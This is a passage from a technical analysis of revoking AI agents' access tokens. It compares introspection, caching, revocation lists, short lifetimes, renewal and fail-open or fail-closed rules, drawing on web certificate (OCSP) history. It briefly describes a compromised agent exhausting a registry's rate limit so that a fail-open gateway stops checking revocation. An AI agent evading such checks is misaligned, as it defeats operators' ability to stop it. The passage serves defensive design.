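The required fields also don't include a random number from the gateway, which Ellison's one-time revalidations do have, so an old signed answer looks as genuine as a new one. The gateway has to rely on the TLS connection to match the answer to its question, and it can compare the creation time with its own clock.

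The signed introspection answer and the agent's token can both be JSON Web Tokens signed by the same server, so someone might try to present an answer as a token. RFC 9701 gives answers their own type label, and gateways must check that label before they accept anything as an access token.

### How caching restores the exposure window

To reduce the number of queries, the gateway can cache each answer for *c* seconds and reuse it for later calls with the same token. Richer permits caching up to the token's expiry time, but points out that highly sensitive systems can turn it off.

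Suppose the gateway caches an "active" response for ten seconds. If the company revokes the token just after the gateway receives that response, the agent can make about 20 more calls before the gateway checks again.

Two other delays add to *c*:

- *d* is the longest time before every copy of the issuer's database contains a new revocation.
- *w* is the longest time the gateway waits for an answer.

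If the company revokes the token at time *r*, the server can't produce an active answer after *r + d*. The last active answer therefore reaches the gateway before *r + d + w*, and the gateway discards it *c* seconds later. This gives:

exposure window < min(d + w + c, time left until the token expires)

The bound assumes the gateway refuses calls when it can't get a new answer. Someone who controls the network can delay an answer until the gateway's timeout but can't change the answer itself. When *d* and *w* are small, the window is about *c*. With no caching it shrinks to *d + w*, which can be a fraction of a second.

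A ten-second cache gives nearly the same bound as a signed list with a ten-second freshness limit, but the number of requests grows with the number of agents. For a thousand agents like the purchasing agent, the gateway would send about 90,000 queries in 15 minutes, compared with 90 list fetches. If ten-second-old information is acceptable for every token, there is little reason to prefer introspection.

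Caching also weakens the issuer's control over the running total. While the gateway uses a cached answer, it doesn't query the authorization server about the next 20 calls. If each call placed an order, the agent could spend $10,000, even if the server's limit were lower.

### Drafts that require a live check

Tier 2, Singla's default for sensitive operations, requires a live check. Verifiers may not cache the answer, and they must refuse the operation if they can't reach the registry. Singla argues that the strength of a check should match the risk, and that quick revocation limits how long an attacker can benefit from a successful prompt injection.

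In a Tier 2 check, the verifier must check the revocation status and fetch a fresh copy of the signed permissions of every agent in the delegation chain. By default, it may fetch permissions for up to three ancestors. With three ancestors, one tool call needs at least five requests to the registry, one for the revocation status and four for the permissions.

If ordering were a Tier 2 permission and searching were Tier 1, a token for both would require a live check on every search, because a token's riskiest permission sets its tier. The purchasing agent could avoid this by issuing one token for searching and another for ordering. If one call in a hundred is an order, the gateway would then make about 18 live checks in 15 minutes instead of 1,800.

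Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, goes further and makes the issuer part of every call. In this individual draft from July 2026, a Delegation Server stores the OAuth tokens and other credentials that the user has deposited for outside services, and the agent never receives them. A call works as follows:

1. The agent sends its delegation token, a fresh proof of possession and the requested operation to the server.
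2. The server checks the token, the proof and the agent's permissions.
3. It retrieves the stored credential and calls the outside service itself.
4. It returns only the service's response to the agent.

The same party thus issues and verifies the token, so the check doesn't need a separate query. The server can enforce limits that depend on earlier calls, such as the maximum of ten calls in Sweeney's sample permission. This arrangement also works with existing services that don't understand capability tokens.

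Sweeney's draft requires the server to invalidate a revoked token within one second and all tokens derived from it within five. Within those limits, the purchasing agent could still make two calls, and an agent with a derived token could make ten. Sweeney considers gradual propagation unacceptable because an attacker can use a prompt to turn an agent against its user at any time. The draft contrasts this design with Niyikiza's, in which agents derive tokens offline. Sweeney gives up offline derivation in exchange for quick revocation. Tokens still expire, with a recommended lifetime of 15 minutes and a maximum of one hour.

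Sweeney argues that a compromised agent has no credentials to leak. That is true of the stored credentials, but the design keeps them all in one place, where a break-in would expose many users at once. The server also handles the content of every request and response, while an introspection server receives only the token and whatever the gateway adds.

Sweeney plans an option in which the Delegation Server issues access tokens that agents can present directly to services. The server would no longer be part of each call, so its one-second limit would not guarantee that those services learned of a revocation. The services would need introspection or a revocation list.

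Subramanian and Sengupta accept the delay of an online check in most cases because the check lets issuers revoke tokens at short notice. They still prefer not to require a central service, and suggest some alternatives. One is to issue five-minute tokens and let agents renew them, so a revoked agent fails at its next renewal. Another is for the service to check each parent token in turn, which takes longer as the delegation chain grows.

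Subramanian and Sengupta's most elaborate alternative is a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that represents the whole set of valid tokens. They describe the cryptography as complex to manage. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set. When the issuer removes a token and publishes a new value, that token's proof fails. Verifiers would still need the new value, so the accumulator has the same freshness problem as a list.

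### Delay, load and ways to reduce them

Like Subramanian and Sengupta, Richer and Sweeney give no measured delays, so the query times here are assumed. If the purchasing agent waits for each call to finish before making the next, a 20-millisecond query before each call adds 36 seconds over 1,800 calls, and a 100-millisecond query adds three minutes. The same delay per call would hardly matter for an agent that takes several seconds to choose each action.

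A gateway can hide some of the delay by sending the query while it makes its own checks. It could even start a catalogue search at once and withhold the results until the answer arrives. It can't send an order early, because an order takes effect as soon as the supplier receives it.

The issuer can also put copies of its service, called replicas, close to the gateways. This shortens each query but increases *d*, because a revocation has to reach every replica. Singla allows replicas 45 seconds to synchronize and 60 seconds for the whole process, including the revocation of agents further down the delegation chain. If a Tier 2 verifier queries a replica that is 45 seconds behind, the purchasing agent can make 90 more calls after its revocation. A signed list with a 30-second freshness limit would have a shorter exposure window than this "real-time" check. Each replica could confirm its answer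 with the main database first, but that would bring back the delay that replicas are meant to avoid.

Replicas can also report valid tokens as inactive. If a replica looks up each token in a database, it may not yet have the record of a token that the company issued a second ago. A server that verifies the token's signature and looks up only revocations avoids this problem. A gateway that caches inactive answers shouldn't keep them for long, because the missing record may reach the replica soon afterward.

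The table below compares the options for the purchasing agent, whose token has 840 seconds left when the company revokes it. In the last row, the gateway checks only the signature and expiry when the agent searches.

| Arrangement | Queries in 15 minutes | Longest exposure, apart from waiting time | Calls possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query on every call, one database | 1,800 | None | None |
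| Query on every call, replica up to 45 seconds behind | 1,800 | 45 seconds | 90 |
| Answers cached for 10 seconds | About 90 | 10 seconds | 20 |
| Live query for orders only | About 18 | None for orders, 840 seconds for searches | No orders, about 1,660 searches |

Querying only for orders adds the least overhead and still stops all spending immediately when a token is revoked. It suits the purchasing agent because a catalogue search does little harm. If the agent could also read confidential contracts, the company would need to treat reading them as sensitive too.

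### OCSP and its withdrawal from the web

Web browsers have long used a similar query, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sends the serial number of a website's certificate to the certificate authority that issued it, and receives a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. Since 2025, several authorities have stopped offering OCSP or announced plans to stop, and rely on revocation lists instead.

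Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, switched off OCSP on 6 August 2025. In April 2025, Google Trust Services announced that it would drop OCSP for most of its certificates later that year, for efficiency and to follow industry practice. In October, it postponed the removal to 1 May 2026 because some customers still depended on OCSP. On 2 March 2026, HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, stopped including OCSP addresses by default in new public website certificates, with exceptions for special uses.

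Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as Let's Encrypt's main reason for ending its OCSP service. Each query revealed to the certificate authority which website a person at a particular network address was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but it could have kept some by accident or been ordered by a court to collect it.

Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov warn that introspection tells the issuer when a client is using a service, and possibly when its user is active. If that is unacceptable, they recommend putting the necessary data in the token itself, which gives up the live check. The same concern applies to agents when an outside provider issues their tokens.

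Aas's other reason is the work of running the service. Let's Encrypt's service was busiest in early 2025, when it handled about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second. About 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers, and a content delivery network donated by Akamai answered the rest.

Query volume won't be a problem for a company with a few dozen agents. But 70,000 agents like the purchasing agent would produce 140,000 queries a second, and answering them from copies stored on a content delivery network would bring back the exposure window. A large provider of agent tokens would therefore have to build more capacity of its own than Let's Encrypt did for the same number of queries.

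Aas also describes OCSP as unnecessary now that Let's Encrypt publishes lists, but this argument applies less well to introspection. Most OCSP servers signed their answers in advance and let them stay valid for days, so browsers made an online query without getting current information. A list could replace that service with little loss. Introspection without caching returns the token's status at the time of the query, apart from any replication delay, which is more current than a list can be.

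Online introspection does share OCSP's dependence on a single service. Google Trust Services' *Incident affecting OCSP* (2026) records an 82-minute disruption on 15 April 2026. Many browsers continue when OCSP doesn't respond, so website visitors may not notice an outage. But a Tier 2 verifier under Singla's rules would have to refuse every call until its registry recovered.

The withdrawal also directly affects Singla's Tier 3, which is for regulated and high-value uses. Tier 3 adds mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, to Tier 2's live check. One passage of the draft requires Tier 3 systems to support OCSP for those certificates, while another also accepts an equivalent method. Organizations that use public certificates may increasingly find no OCSP address in them, and would then need an equivalent method or their own certificate authority.

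## The case for relying on expiry alone

Signed lists and introspection both require the company to run another service alongside the one that issues tokens. If the purchasing agent's token lasted one minute instead of 15, the company might not need either. The gateway already refuses expired tokens, so a revoked token would stop working within a minute.

The value of a faster revocation check depends on how soon somebody notices that the agent has gone wrong. If that takes ten minutes, an agent with one-minute tokens and no revocation check can misbehave for up to 660 seconds and make 1,320 calls. A list polled every ten seconds would cut that to about 615 seconds and prevent 90 of those calls. If a monitoring system detects the problem after one second, the list still prevents 90 calls, but out of only 122. The case for expiry alone is therefore stronger where detection is slow and each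 call does little harm.

A revocation service also adds problems of its own. An operator may forget to set a freshness limit, or a replica may fall behind. An introspection endpoint needs credentials for every gateway, and anyone who steals the key that signs revocation lists can publish an empty list. With expiry alone, an attacker gains no extra time by cutting the gateway off from the network, because the gateway needs only its clock to refuse an expired token. The operator also doesn't have to decide what the gateway should do when a status check fails.

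### Renewal as the point of control

Without a revocation check, the issuer withdraws permission by declining to renew it. For the purchasing agent, renewal would work as follows:

1. Shortly before its token expires, the agent asks the authorization server for a new one and signs the request with its private key.
2. The server looks up whether the company has revoked the agent's permission, cancelled the task or changed its limits.
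3. If the agent may continue, the server signs a new token with a new expiry time. Otherwise it refuses.
4. The gateway makes its usual offline checks on whichever token the agent presents.

Relying on expiry alone works only if the server checks whether an agent has been revoked before renewing its token. If the server renewed any unexpired token with a valid signature, a revoked agent could continue indefinitely. The agent must also have no other way to get new tokens, so expiry alone would not work in Singla's AIP draft, where agents sign their own.

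Website certificates also depend on renewal. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that the holder is expected to apply for a new certificate before the current one expires. The X.509 format allows an expiry date that means "forever", but APNIC considers it foolhardy to use.

The exposure window is the time left on the agent's newest token. Let *L* be the token's full lifetime, with *d* and *e* again standing for the issuer's replication delay and the gateway's clock error. If the company revokes the agent's permission at time *r*, the server signs the last new token before *r + d*, and that token expires *L* seconds later. This gives:

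exposure window < d + L + e

The bound for a signed list is the same, with the freshness limit in place of *L*. A new token is a dated statement from the issuer that the agent may still act, so a five-minute token gives the gateway the same assurance as a list with a five-minute freshness limit. If agents renew exactly at expiry and revocations come at random moments, the average exposure is half the lifetime, or 150 seconds for a five-minute token.

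### Two agent designs that rely on short lifetimes

Niyikiza omits revocation of individual tokens from the draft, treating this as an inherent tradeoff of offline verification, but allows for a later companion document on revocation. The draft lists revocation as one remedy for a stolen agent key and expiry as the alternative for short-lived tokens, but builds in only expiry.

The draft recommends different lifetimes for the root token, which the issuer signs, and the leaf token at the end of a chain, which an agent presents to the gateway. The root should last only as long as the whole task, and the leaf about as long as a single tool call. Niyikiza argues that short lifetimes add little overhead when the issuer is available, because agents can derive the later tokens offline.

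If the company took this advice literally, each leaf for the purchasing agent would last half a second, because the agent makes two calls a second. That is too short to allow for clock errors. Niyikiza suggests a tolerance of 5 to 10 seconds for the timestamps on agents' proofs in well-synchronized cloud systems, so a practical leaf would probably have to last at least that long.

A short-lived leaf limits its holder but not the agent that derived it. A reviewer of Niyikiza's draft pointed out in June 2026 that deriving a token leaves its parent valid. An attacker who controls the holder of a six-hour root can therefore derive a new leaf every ten seconds for six hours without contacting the issuer. Niyikiza warns that a 24-hour root grants 24 hours of authority, however narrow its permissions. The purchasing agent could make 172,800 calls in that time.

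The issuer has to renew the root token every few minutes to keep control. Each derived token contains a hash of its parent and can't expire later than its parent, so agents must derive the whole chain again after each renewal. They can do this locally, so the issuer handles only one request every five minutes for a five-minute root with 20 tokens below it.

Gateways also need their own limit on token lifetime. The draft recommends an upper bound of 90 days for any token but advises much shorter lifetimes in practice. If an operator left the gateway's limit at 90 days, an issuer could mistakenly create a token that stayed valid for three months with no way to revoke it.

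*AIP* (Prakash, March 2026), a research paper separate from Singla's draft, prefers tokens that last less than an hour over revocation infrastructure, and its worked example uses a 30-minute token. When an agent creates a temporary agent for a single job, the temporary agent receives a token that typically lasts minutes and a new key that serves as its identity. Replacing that key means creating a new identity, so expiry is the simplest way to end the agent's authority.

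An agent's published identity document may give the address of a revocation list, but neither of Prakash's two reference implementations checks the list. Prakash lists the lack of revocation as a limitation, particularly when a stolen key requires an immediate response, and leaves a full mechanism to version 2.

Prakash's measurements support local verification but don't make a strong case against online checks. The Rust implementation verifies a simple token in 0.049 milliseconds on average. In a test where one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent delegated to another, the protocol added about 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2,749. A 20-millisecond introspection query would take more than eight times as long as the protocol but would add less than 1% to the total. The tests ran on one machine, so they don't show how a real network would perform.

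Prakash also ran 600 simulated attacks of six kinds, and the implementations rejected all of them. In 100 of them, the token had expired a minute earlier. None of the attacks used a revoked but unexpired token, which the implementations would have accepted. With a 30-minute token, the purchasing agent could make up to 3,600 calls after revocation. The token's budget wouldn't cap total spending, because Prakash's verifier doesn't keep a running count.

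### Rivest's case for newer certificates

The argument for replacing revocation with fresh credentials is much older than these designs. In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest started from the view, which Ellison reports, that whoever accepts a certificate takes the risk and should decide how recent the evidence must be. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may require proof of employment that is at most a day old, which it can't get if the company publishes its revocation list weekly. Rivest concluded that periodic lists are wrong in principle because the issuer's schedule determines how recent the evidence can be.

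Rivest then made the presenter responsible for obtaining the evidence. The presenter can query the issuer as easily as the verifier can, and may be able to reuse the evidence elsewhere. A busy verifier can reply that all evidence must be less than a week old and then discard the request, which also makes the verifier harder to overload. The simplest recent evidence is a newly issued certificate. Rivest allowed one exception, for a verifier that needs an absolutely current answer and can make an online check itself.

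This arrangement works even if whoever presents the token is hostile. A compromised agent can't forge a newer token, and if it withholds one, the gateway refuses the call.

The company could apply the idea without changing the token format. Its gateway could accept tokens up to 15 minutes old for catalogue searches but require one issued in the last 60 seconds for an order. An agent with an older token would have to renew it before ordering. After revocation, the agent could place orders for at most 60 seconds, plus any clock error and replication delay, while searches would need no extra renewals. With delegated tokens, the gateway would have to measure the age of the root token, because an agent sets the issue time on any token it derives and could make a leaf token that looks new from a root that is hours old.

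Rivest also suggested dividing a certificate's life into phases. The issuer would guarantee the certificate until one date and expect it to remain good until a later one, when it would expire. Between those dates, verifiers could accept it when little was at stake and otherwise ask for a newer one. For a 15-minute agent token, the guaranteed phase might be the first minute. The company would then have to honour an order placed in that minute even if it had just revoked the token.

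Rivest's scheme handles stolen keys separately. The owner signs a "suicide note" that declares the key invalid and sends it to a network of "suicide bureaus". If a bureau has received no such note, it gives the owner a dated certificate of health to present with their other certificates. This scheme eliminates revocation lists but still needs a status service, which the presenter must query instead of the verifier. With short-lived agent tokens, the issuer can do the bureau's job by refusing to renew a token bound to a stolen key, once somebody has reported the theft.

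### McDaniel and Rubin's reply

In *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) separated the features of revocation lists from Rivest's assumptions about where people would use them. They analysed three environments and concluded that lists are the most efficient option in some.

In *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, Li and Feigenbaum also dispute who bears the risk. In their example, a shopper sends a credit-card number to an online store. The shopper's liability is limited, but the store may lose its reputation if someone impersonates it. On this view, the store has more reason than the shopper to care whether its certificate is still good.

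Li and Feigenbaum side mostly with Rivest on risk. They argue that the shopper or the shopper's insurer has more to lose from a single fraudulent transaction than the store does. The store can recommend a limit on the age of the evidence, but only the shopper's software can enforce it during the transaction. An insurer can enforce a limit afterwards by refusing to pay unless the shopper proves that the software followed it. A company could similarly agree with its suppliers that a supplier bears the loss on any order it accepts with a token more than a minute old.

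Li and Feigenbaum do agree with McDaniel and Rubin that the efficiency of lists depends on the setting. Lists work well when a few well-connected verifiers handle many requests from many certificate holders, as when an internal web server authenticates employees. They work poorly for shoppers' browsers, because there are many browsers and each makes few requests. In that case, it is better for the store to obtain one proof that its certificate is still valid and show it to every visitor.

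The company's tool gateway closely resembles the internal web server, because it handles every call from every agent. Rivest's arrangement suits outside suppliers better, because a supplier that receives one order a week has little reason to fetch a list every ten seconds.

### Website certificates that last a week

The largest use of expiry without revocation may eventually be on the web. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree rules for public website certificates, doesn't require authorities to support revocation for short-lived certificates or include revocation information in them. "Short-lived" meant at most ten days for certificates issued from 15 March 2024, and has meant at most seven days for those issued since 15 March 2026. Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate in February 2025 and made these certificates generally available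 in January 2026. They last 160 hours, and website operators have to opt in.

Forum members had argued over the idea in 2015. In the mailing-list thread *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, one participant objected that it would create an "un-revocable class of certificates for the first time". They conceded that live checks may not protect people whose connections an attacker controls, but argued that the attacker might slip up and reveal the attack to others. They proposed instead short-lived certificates for which the website must supply a recent OCSP answer of only a few hundred bytes. The website fetches this answer for the visitor, much as Rivest had recommended.

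In the *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot* thread, Robin Alden of Comodo, a certificate authority, claimed that supporters of short-lived certificates considered revocation worthless because it was imperfect. Smith (2015) called this a "terrible mischaracterization" of his argument.

If a gateway uses introspection, the issuer learns when someone presents an agent's revoked token. With expiry alone, the issuer learns this only if someone tries to renew the token, and a thief who has copied both the token and the key may never do so. To find such use, the company would have to compare the gateway's records with its own list of revocations.

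A lifetime of several days is much easier to justify for a website's key than for an agent's authority. A thief with a website's key can impersonate the site only to people whose traffic the thief can also intercept or redirect, while a thief with an agent's token and key can place orders directly through the gateway. A website's name and key also seldom change within a week, but a company may cancel a purchasing task minutes after it starts. A purchasing agent with a 160-hour token could make 1,152,000 calls after revocation and, at one $500 order per hundred calls, spend $5.76 million.

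### Renewal traffic

The issuer's load is the number of agents divided by the token lifetime. The table assumes 10,000 agents that each hold one token and renew it at expiry. The last column gives the most calls one agent making two calls a second could make after revocation, ignoring clock error and replication delay.

| Token lifetime | Renewals per second | Calls possible after revocation |
|---|---|---|
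| 30 seconds | 333 | 60 |
| 1 minute | 167 | 120 |
| 5 minutes | 33 | 600 |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 1,800 |
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 7,200 |
| 24 hours | 0.12 | 172,800 |

These rates are much lower than the 20,000 queries a second that the same agents would generate if the gateway used introspection on every call. Prakash's Rust implementation creates a simple token in 0.018 milliseconds, so creating 33 takes less than a millisecond of processor time. Authenticating the agents and looking up their status probably takes longer. If each agent needs a separate token for each of five services, the load rises to 167 renewals a second at a five-minute lifetime.

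The potential loss is harder to accept than the traffic. An agent under an attacker's control could place orders more often than once per hundred calls. If it placed a $500 order with every call, 600 calls would cost the company $300,000, and even a 30-second token would allow $30,000 in orders.

When there are few gateways, a signed list limits exposure to the same degree as expiry alone with far fewer requests. With 15-minute tokens and one gateway that polls every ten seconds, the issuer handles about 11 requests a second, and a 30-second freshness limit caps the exposure at roughly 30 seconds. Expiry alone would need 333 renewals a second to match that. Above about 3,200 gateways, expiry alone needs fewer requests, because polling adds more than the shorter token lifetime would. A content delivery network could answer most of the polls, but the issuer would still have to decide each renewal.

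### Outages and clock error

In expiry-only mode, the gateway no longer depends on the issuer, but the agents still do. If agents renew only at the moment of expiry, some stop as soon as the authorization server fails, and all stop within one token lifetime. An agent that instead renews a five-minute token after four minutes can always continue for at least one minute without the server. However, renewing early raises the load for 10,000 agents from 33 to 42 requests a second, and the average exposure from 150 to 180 seconds.

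Longer outages require tokens that last much longer. During an outage like the 82-minute disruption to Google's OCSP service in April 2026, every agent with a five-minute token would be idle for at least 77 minutes. To keep working, an agent would always need at least 82 minutes left on its token. Two-hour tokens renewed every 38 minutes would be enough, but an agent could then make up to 14,400 calls after its token was revoked.

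Agents that start together also renew their tokens together. If 10,000 agents begin work at nine o'clock, the server may receive 10,000 requests at once every five minutes, even though the average is 33 a second. The same rush can follow an outage. Agents can avoid it by renewing at slightly randomized times.

Clock error matters more as token lifetimes shrink. A gateway whose clock runs 30 seconds behind accepts a five-minute token for 330 seconds, an increase of 10%, but it accepts a 30-second token for twice as long as intended. If the clock runs 30 seconds ahead, the gateway treats the 30-second token as expired as soon as it is issued. An attacker who can set the gateway's clock back can also make expired tokens valid again, so a gateway that relies on expiry alone needs a protected time source.

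### Long tasks

A six-hour purchasing task needs 72 five-minute tokens. Each renewal lets the issuer reconsider the task, but an automatic server approves the renewal unless somebody has recorded a reason to refuse. A company that wants someone to review the task every hour has to build that rule into the server.

The agent may also have to wait overnight for a person to approve an order. If it isn't running, its token expires, and it can't use the expired token to get a new one. The server should therefore check the agent's key and the server's own record of the task before issuing a new token. That way, the agent also can't resume in the morning if the company cancelled the task overnight. A call can also outlast its token, because the gateway normally checks the token only when the call begins.

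Niyikiza accepts that agents with intermittent connections may need longer-lived tokens, and warns that these give an attacker more time. A warehouse agent that connects to the issuer once a day needs a token that lasts at least 24 hours. If the warehouse's gateway is online all day, a revocation list could stop that agent within seconds, while expiry alone could take a day. If the gateway also connects only once a day, neither a list nor introspection can deliver a revocation any sooner.

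## What a verifier should do when the status check gets no answer

The purchasing agent sends an order, and the gateway queries the authorization server about the token but gets no reply. The token has a valid signature and expires in ten minutes. The company may have just revoked it, or the server may only be restarting. A gateway that fails closed refuses the call when it can't determine the token's status, and one that fails open permits it. Before applying either rule, the gateway needs a definition of what counts as an answer and a limit on how long to wait for one.

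### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Example | What the gateway has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The server replies `"active": true` | The token was good when the server replied |
| Revoked | The server replies `"active": false` | It must refuse the call, and asking again won't help |
| Definite error | The server rejects the gateway's own expired credential (401) or reports that it is overloaded (503) | Nothing about the token, but it can stop waiting |
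| No answer in time | The connection hangs | Nothing about the token, and the waiting time is gone |

The token's status remains unknown whether the check returns an error or gets no answer. Retrying may work if the server was overloaded, but it won't help if a credential has expired, because an operator has to replace it.

Software that stores the status as true or false cannot record "unknown", so the result of an unanswered check depends on how the programmer happened to write the condition. "Refuse if revoked" lets the token through (fails open), while "permit if active" rejects it (fails closed).

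The gateway also needs to tell the agent why it refused. Under Singla's AIP draft, a revoked agent gets status 403 with the code `agent_revoked`, while an unreachable registry produces a 503 with the code `registry_unavailable`. The 503 should also include a retry time and identify the service that failed. But the draft isn't consistent about this. If the same outage stops the verifier from fetching the permissions of an agent higher in the delegation chain, the error is `manifest_invalid`, with status 403. If a Tier 3 verifier can't determine the status of a client certificate, the error is `invalid_token`, with status 401. An agent that treats 401 and 403 as final could abandon its task over a brief outage.

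### One deadline for the whole check

A bounded timeout is a single deadline that covers the connection, the response and all retries. Once it passes, the gateway treats the status as unknown. Separate limits add up, so a gateway that allows half a second to connect, half a second for the response and three attempts may wait three seconds. A limit that restarts whenever data arrives may never expire, because a slow server can keep sending a few bytes at a time.

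A verifier should limit how long it waits for an answer, because waiting calls can fill the gateway. The number of calls a gateway holds open is their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one waits. At 200 calls a second, a 30-second wait holds 6,000 calls open, and a half-second wait holds 100. If the gateway has room for 1,000 open calls, the 30-second wait fills it in five seconds. After that it can't accept new calls, even those that need no status check.

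Apple had this problem on 12 November 2020, the day it released macOS Big Sur. When someone opened an app, macOS could query an Apple server about the developer's certificate. The check failed open, so a Mac with no internet connection opened apps normally. Failing open did not help that day because the server was reachable but very slow, and the check took too long to fail. Macs around the world waited for the server while apps appeared to hang. Users found they could fix the problem by disconnecting from the internet or blocking the server's address, because macOS then got an immediate failure and carried on. Apple later promised stronger protection against server failures.

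A deadline can also be too short. *Phase 0 Research* (2026), from the open-source cloud platform project CNOE, describes an agent gateway that allowed 200 milliseconds for each authorization check. These checks covered permissions rather than revocation, but the gateway had to wait for them too. When an agent listed its tools, the gateway sent a check for every tool route at once. A cold or busy permission service handled the checks one after another, and many missed the deadline. The gateway refused those routes with 403 errors, so working tools appeared unavailable. The maintainers raised the default deadline to ten seconds and let operators change it. With a ten-second deadline and 200 calls a second, a service that stopped responding could hold 2,000 calls open.

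Average response times are a poor basis for choosing the deadline for a status check. Adam Langley, a Google software developer, reported on his blog, ImperialViolet (2012), that successful OCSP queries, which check whether a web certificate has been revoked, took a median of about 300 milliseconds but a mean of nearly a second. A minority of very slow answers must have pulled up the mean, and a half-second deadline would have cut them off. It is safer to base the deadline on the time within which 99.9% of queries finish in normal operation, and then check that the verifier can hold open all the calls that would build up during a wait that long.

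### Rules in the agent specifications

Section 11 of Singla's AIP draft requires verifiers to fail closed in all three tiers. If a Tier 1 verifier's list has passed its next-update time and the verifier can't get a newer one, it must refuse with `registry_unavailable`, the same error a Tier 2 verifier returns when it can't reach the registry.

The draft sets no time limit for the revocation query, so a verifier that gives up after 200 milliseconds and one that waits a minute would both comply. It does set limits for a neighbouring step, the lookup of identity documents, allowing at most two seconds for each remote attempt and five seconds in total for each token. Developers could use the same limits for revocation, although a five-second wait at 200 calls a second would keep 1,000 calls open at once.

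The draft is right to reject stale lists. Whether a list is stale or a query goes unanswered, the gateway has no statement from the issuer recent enough to rule out a revocation, and an attacker can cause either situation by blocking traffic. The same rule should therefore cover both.

When Legant's gateway looks up each token in the revocation database, it treats a database error as "not active" and refuses the call. But its signed feed fails open by default when it is stale. If a company used the feed as a fallback for the database, an attacker who blocked both would get the call permitted. Legant's documentation gives no timeout for the database query either.

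Two other agent designs leave more to the operator. ArdurAI's *revocation v0.1* requires a verifier that can't establish the necessary freshness to follow its "local fail-closed policy". Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, for a system that gives agents signed identities, lets the operator choose whether a verifier fails open or closed when its list is stale.

### Failing open, and what happened in browsers

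Failing open keeps agents working when the issuer is down, and in most outages probably nobody is trying to use a revoked token. But it also lets anyone who can block the check make a revocation ineffective. An attacker could use the purchasing agent's revoked token for its remaining 840 seconds by blocking the gateway's queries for that long.

Web browsers have failed open for years, accepting a certificate when the revocation check gets no answer. This is known as soft failure. One reason was that a public Wi-Fi hotspot may block the internet until a visitor signs in, so the browser can't check whether the sign-in page's certificate has been revoked. The Register (2012) reported that Langley compared soft failure to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". It works 99% of the time, but not during an attack.

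Langley's argument depends on where the attacker is. To use a stolen website certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then usually drop the status query too. ImperialViolet points out that even an attacker who sees only the traffic to the website is likely to be a large network operator that can divert the query.

Chrome stopped making most online checks in 2012 and began receiving a short list of revocations from Google instead. The list was meant for important revocations, such as those for stolen keys, but ImperialViolet (2014) conceded that certificate authorities mostly hadn't separated these from administrative ones. By 2025 the list covered about 1% of all revocations. That year Firefox gave its desktop users a compressed revocation record that covers nearly all public website certificates, so it rarely needs an online check that an attacker could block.

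The argument became heated in April 2014, after the Heartbleed bug exposed the private keys of many websites. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley told readers that they were "no more secure" with checking switched on. *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, from the software company Gibson Research Corporation, instead recommended a Firefox option that refused any certificate whose OCSP query failed. It reported that the company had used the option since its introduction without "a single problem", but this was only one company's experience. Chung and colleagues measured OCSP servers more widely in 2018 and found that 1.7% of requests failed at the network level and about another 2% produced unusable answers. At that rate, a gateway that failed closed without retrying would refuse about 67 of the purchasing agent's 1,800 calls.

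GRC also defended soft failure, arguing that a browser may have saved a revocation list before the attack began. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* partly supported this, finding that if a user enabled checking in Chrome, lists downloaded at home still gave protection on an untrusted network. But Chrome downloaded lists only for certificates without OCSP, a little over 4% of those then valid, so for most websites the attacker needed only to block the query. A saved list is a good defence if the gateway fetches it regularly, whether or not queries are working.

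The seat-belt argument applies less directly to a gateway in the company's own data centre, because a hijacked purchasing agent doesn't normally control the connection between the gateway and the authorization server. But the agent may still be able to disable the revocation check by making calls quickly. Singla's AIP draft recommends that a registry accept at most 200 reads a minute about any one agent. An agent that makes four calls a second causes 240 revocation queries a minute, so the registry would begin to answer with status 429, "too many requests". A gateway that fails open would then let the agent's calls through without knowing whether its token had been revoked.

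A verifier that follows the draft refuses the call instead, but then anyone who can send the registry enough queries about an honest agent might use up the limit for that agent and get its calls refused. The draft also recommends a limit of 1,000 reads a minute from one network address, which a gateway handling 200 calls a second would reach in five seconds. Registries should offer busy verifiers an API key with a higher limit, and a gateway of that size would need one.

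### Failing closed, and the issuer's outages

If the gateway fails closed, an attacker can't get a revoked token accepted by blocking the check, but each of the issuer's outages becomes an outage for the gateway. A server with 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. An agent making two calls a second around the clock would lose roughly 5,200 calls in that time.

Each additional service that has to respond adds its own outages. For Tier 2 calls, Singla also requires the verifier to look up the identity document that the company behind the agent publishes on its website. If the website also has 99.9% availability and fails at different times from the registry, total downtime rises to about 86 minutes. The verifier may cache the document for five minutes, which would cover the shorter website outages.

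Failing closed also lets an attacker who overloads the authorization server stop every agent that depends on it, without stealing a token. The outage might only delay a purchasing agent's orders, but it could do real damage if an agent handles urgent repairs or medical messages.

The company can compare the two kinds of loss. Let *q* be the share of calls during an outage that use revoked tokens, *L* the loss from permitting one of them, and *V* the loss from refusing a valid call. Failing closed costs less when:

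q × L > (1 − q) × V, or q > V / (L + V)

If a bad order costs $500 and a delayed one costs $1, failing closed is cheaper when more than one order in 501 uses a revoked token. If a bad search and a refused search each cost ten cents, failing closed is cheaper only when more than half of searches use revoked tokens. Estimates of *q*, the share of requests that use revoked tokens, may be too low if they are based on past outages, because an attacker with a revoked token has a reason to cause the next one. For orders, this is a reason to fail closed even if the company has never seen a revoked token used during an outage.

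### Between the two rules

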